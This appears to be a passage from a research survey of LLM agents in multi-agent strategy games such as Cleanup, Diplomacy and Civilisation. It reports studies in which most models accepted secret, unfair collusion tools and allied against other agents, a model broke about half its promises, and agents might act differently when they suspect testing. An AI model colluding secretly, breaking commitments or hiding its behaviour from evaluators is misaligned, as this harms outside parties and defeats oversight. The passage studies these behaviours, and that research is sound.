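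The test therefore measures whether the agents' stated preferences are consistent. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent adds to stability even if it consistently prefers the wrong group. Their theory predicts that at least 35 per cent of episodes will be stable, but this figure includes a factor estimated from the same episodes. Using the factor's theoretical minimum instead lowers the prediction to about 15 per cent. Like a Nash equilibrium, the measure does not account for joint departures. It also assumes that agents report their preferences truthfully, though rivals may have reason not to.

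In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents alliances inside a resource game called Cleanup. Four agents collect apples from an orchard. The apples stop growing if a shared river becomes too polluted, but cleaning it takes time away from collecting. An agent can also freeze a neighbour for five steps. The state includes the agents' positions, the apples and the pollution.

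One agent is offered a secret tool and can choose a partner, who must also consent. One tool lets the partners exchange private messages, and the other gives both of them strategic hints. The alliance changes what the partners observe, but not the payoffs or the physical effects of actions. In a partially observable game, the state therefore has to record the alliance.

Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time, although the offer described them as secret and unfair. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of private messages, but only 30 per cent of its attempts to form an alliance succeeded, because it often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a partner, which refused.

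Zeng and Rudzicz tested the effects of alliances in sequences of 20 Cleanup games with three random seeds, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. After an alliance formed, the other agents almost stopped cleaning the river and freezing opponents. A measure of equality, which is 1 when all agents earn the same, was 0.94 without secret tools, 0.79 with hints and 0.67 with private messages. A value of 0.67 would result if two allies each earned nearly five times as much as each of two outsiders. The results with private messages are more informative than those with hints, because the agents wrote the messages themselves, while the hints gave them ready-made strategies.

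### Games with both holdings and alliances

In Cleanup, the apples an agent collects add to its score but don't help it collect more or defend itself. In Bhandary and colleagues' game, an agent's holdings help it do both, but there are no alliances. Guo and colleagues' game has alliances but no holdings. So none of these experiments can show how agents choose between gaining resources and keeping an ally that protects them, which is the choice the holder faces in the three-agent example.

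Civilisation-style games come closer. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), CivRealm combines resource management, diplomacy, war and long-term development. *CivBench* (2026) tests agents in Civilization VI, where a game can last more than 300 turns and a player can win by diplomacy, conquest, science or other means. *Age of LLM* (2026) also includes diplomacy, but it has only two players, so they cannot ally against a third.

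The variety that makes these games realistic also makes their results hard to interpret, because an agent may lose by choosing a poor ally, neglecting its economy or misusing a tool. Researchers could isolate the effect of alliances by starting several games with the same holdings but different alliances. Duffy and colleagues used a similar method when they replayed a fixed Diplomacy position with different messages.

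### Prompts, training data and deployment

Small changes in wording can change these results greatly. After Duffy and colleagues rewrote their Diplomacy prompt to demand more aggressive play, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three. The two models that had refused Zeng and Rudzicz's secret tools often accepted them when the offer left out the words about unfairness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from never accepting private messages to always accepting them. GPT-4.1 accepted hints 100 per cent of the time when instructed to maximise its score, but 14 per cent of the time without that instruction. GovSim can include a line about what would happen if everyone took as much as they were about to take, so *Theory of Scene* removed it.

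Comparisons under the same prompt can still be informative. In Bhandary and colleagues' game, for example, the effect of announcements doesn't come from a change in the agents' general instructions. But the effect might differ under another prompt, so it is better to repeat the experiment with several prompts. Zeng and Rudzicz used six wordings and showed that a refusal under one is little evidence of how agents will respond to the others. Prompts also have limits, as Piche and colleagues' instructions to reciprocate worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

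Models may also have read about the games during training. Piche and colleagues removed the name "prisoner's dilemma" from their prompt and called the actions A and B, but a model could still recognise the payoffs. Their new game, Trust-and-Split, is better protection. *CivBench* acknowledges that strategy advice for Civilization may appear in training data, but says that every run presents a new situation with hidden information and many decisions. Duffy and colleagues make a similar argument for Diplomacy, and the models' early play supports it. Under the first of the revised prompts, Mistral-Small still told its units to stay where they were 46 per cent of the time, which is unlikely to be expert play recalled from memory. General knowledge, such as the idea of returning favours, is less of a problem because a model would also have it outside the game.

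The hardest question is whether behaviour in a game carries over to real use. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) says its main aim is not to claim that language models behave like people or states. Anthony and colleagues describe Diplomacy as about as abstract as chess, with known rules and a fully visible board. Models may also act differently if they suspect they are being tested, a possibility Zeng and Rudzicz leave for later work. Many of the tested models were small or are now old. Guo and colleagues expect newer models to form more stable groups because they reason more consistently, but have not tested this.

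The same kinds of problems have appeared outside games. Piche and colleagues cite a case from 2025 in which competing crawlers, collecting training data for language models, overloaded small code-hosting sites and took some down. The supposedly isolated agents that METR investigated are another example. Yao and colleagues note that language-model agents are beginning to manage generators and batteries in electricity markets, where their tendency to cooperate could matter to customers.

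These cases make the games relevant, but the rates measured in the games aren't forecasts of what agents will do elsewhere. Kimi-K2 broke about half its promises in a game with no penalty for breaking them, and the same model would face different payoffs under an enforceable contract.
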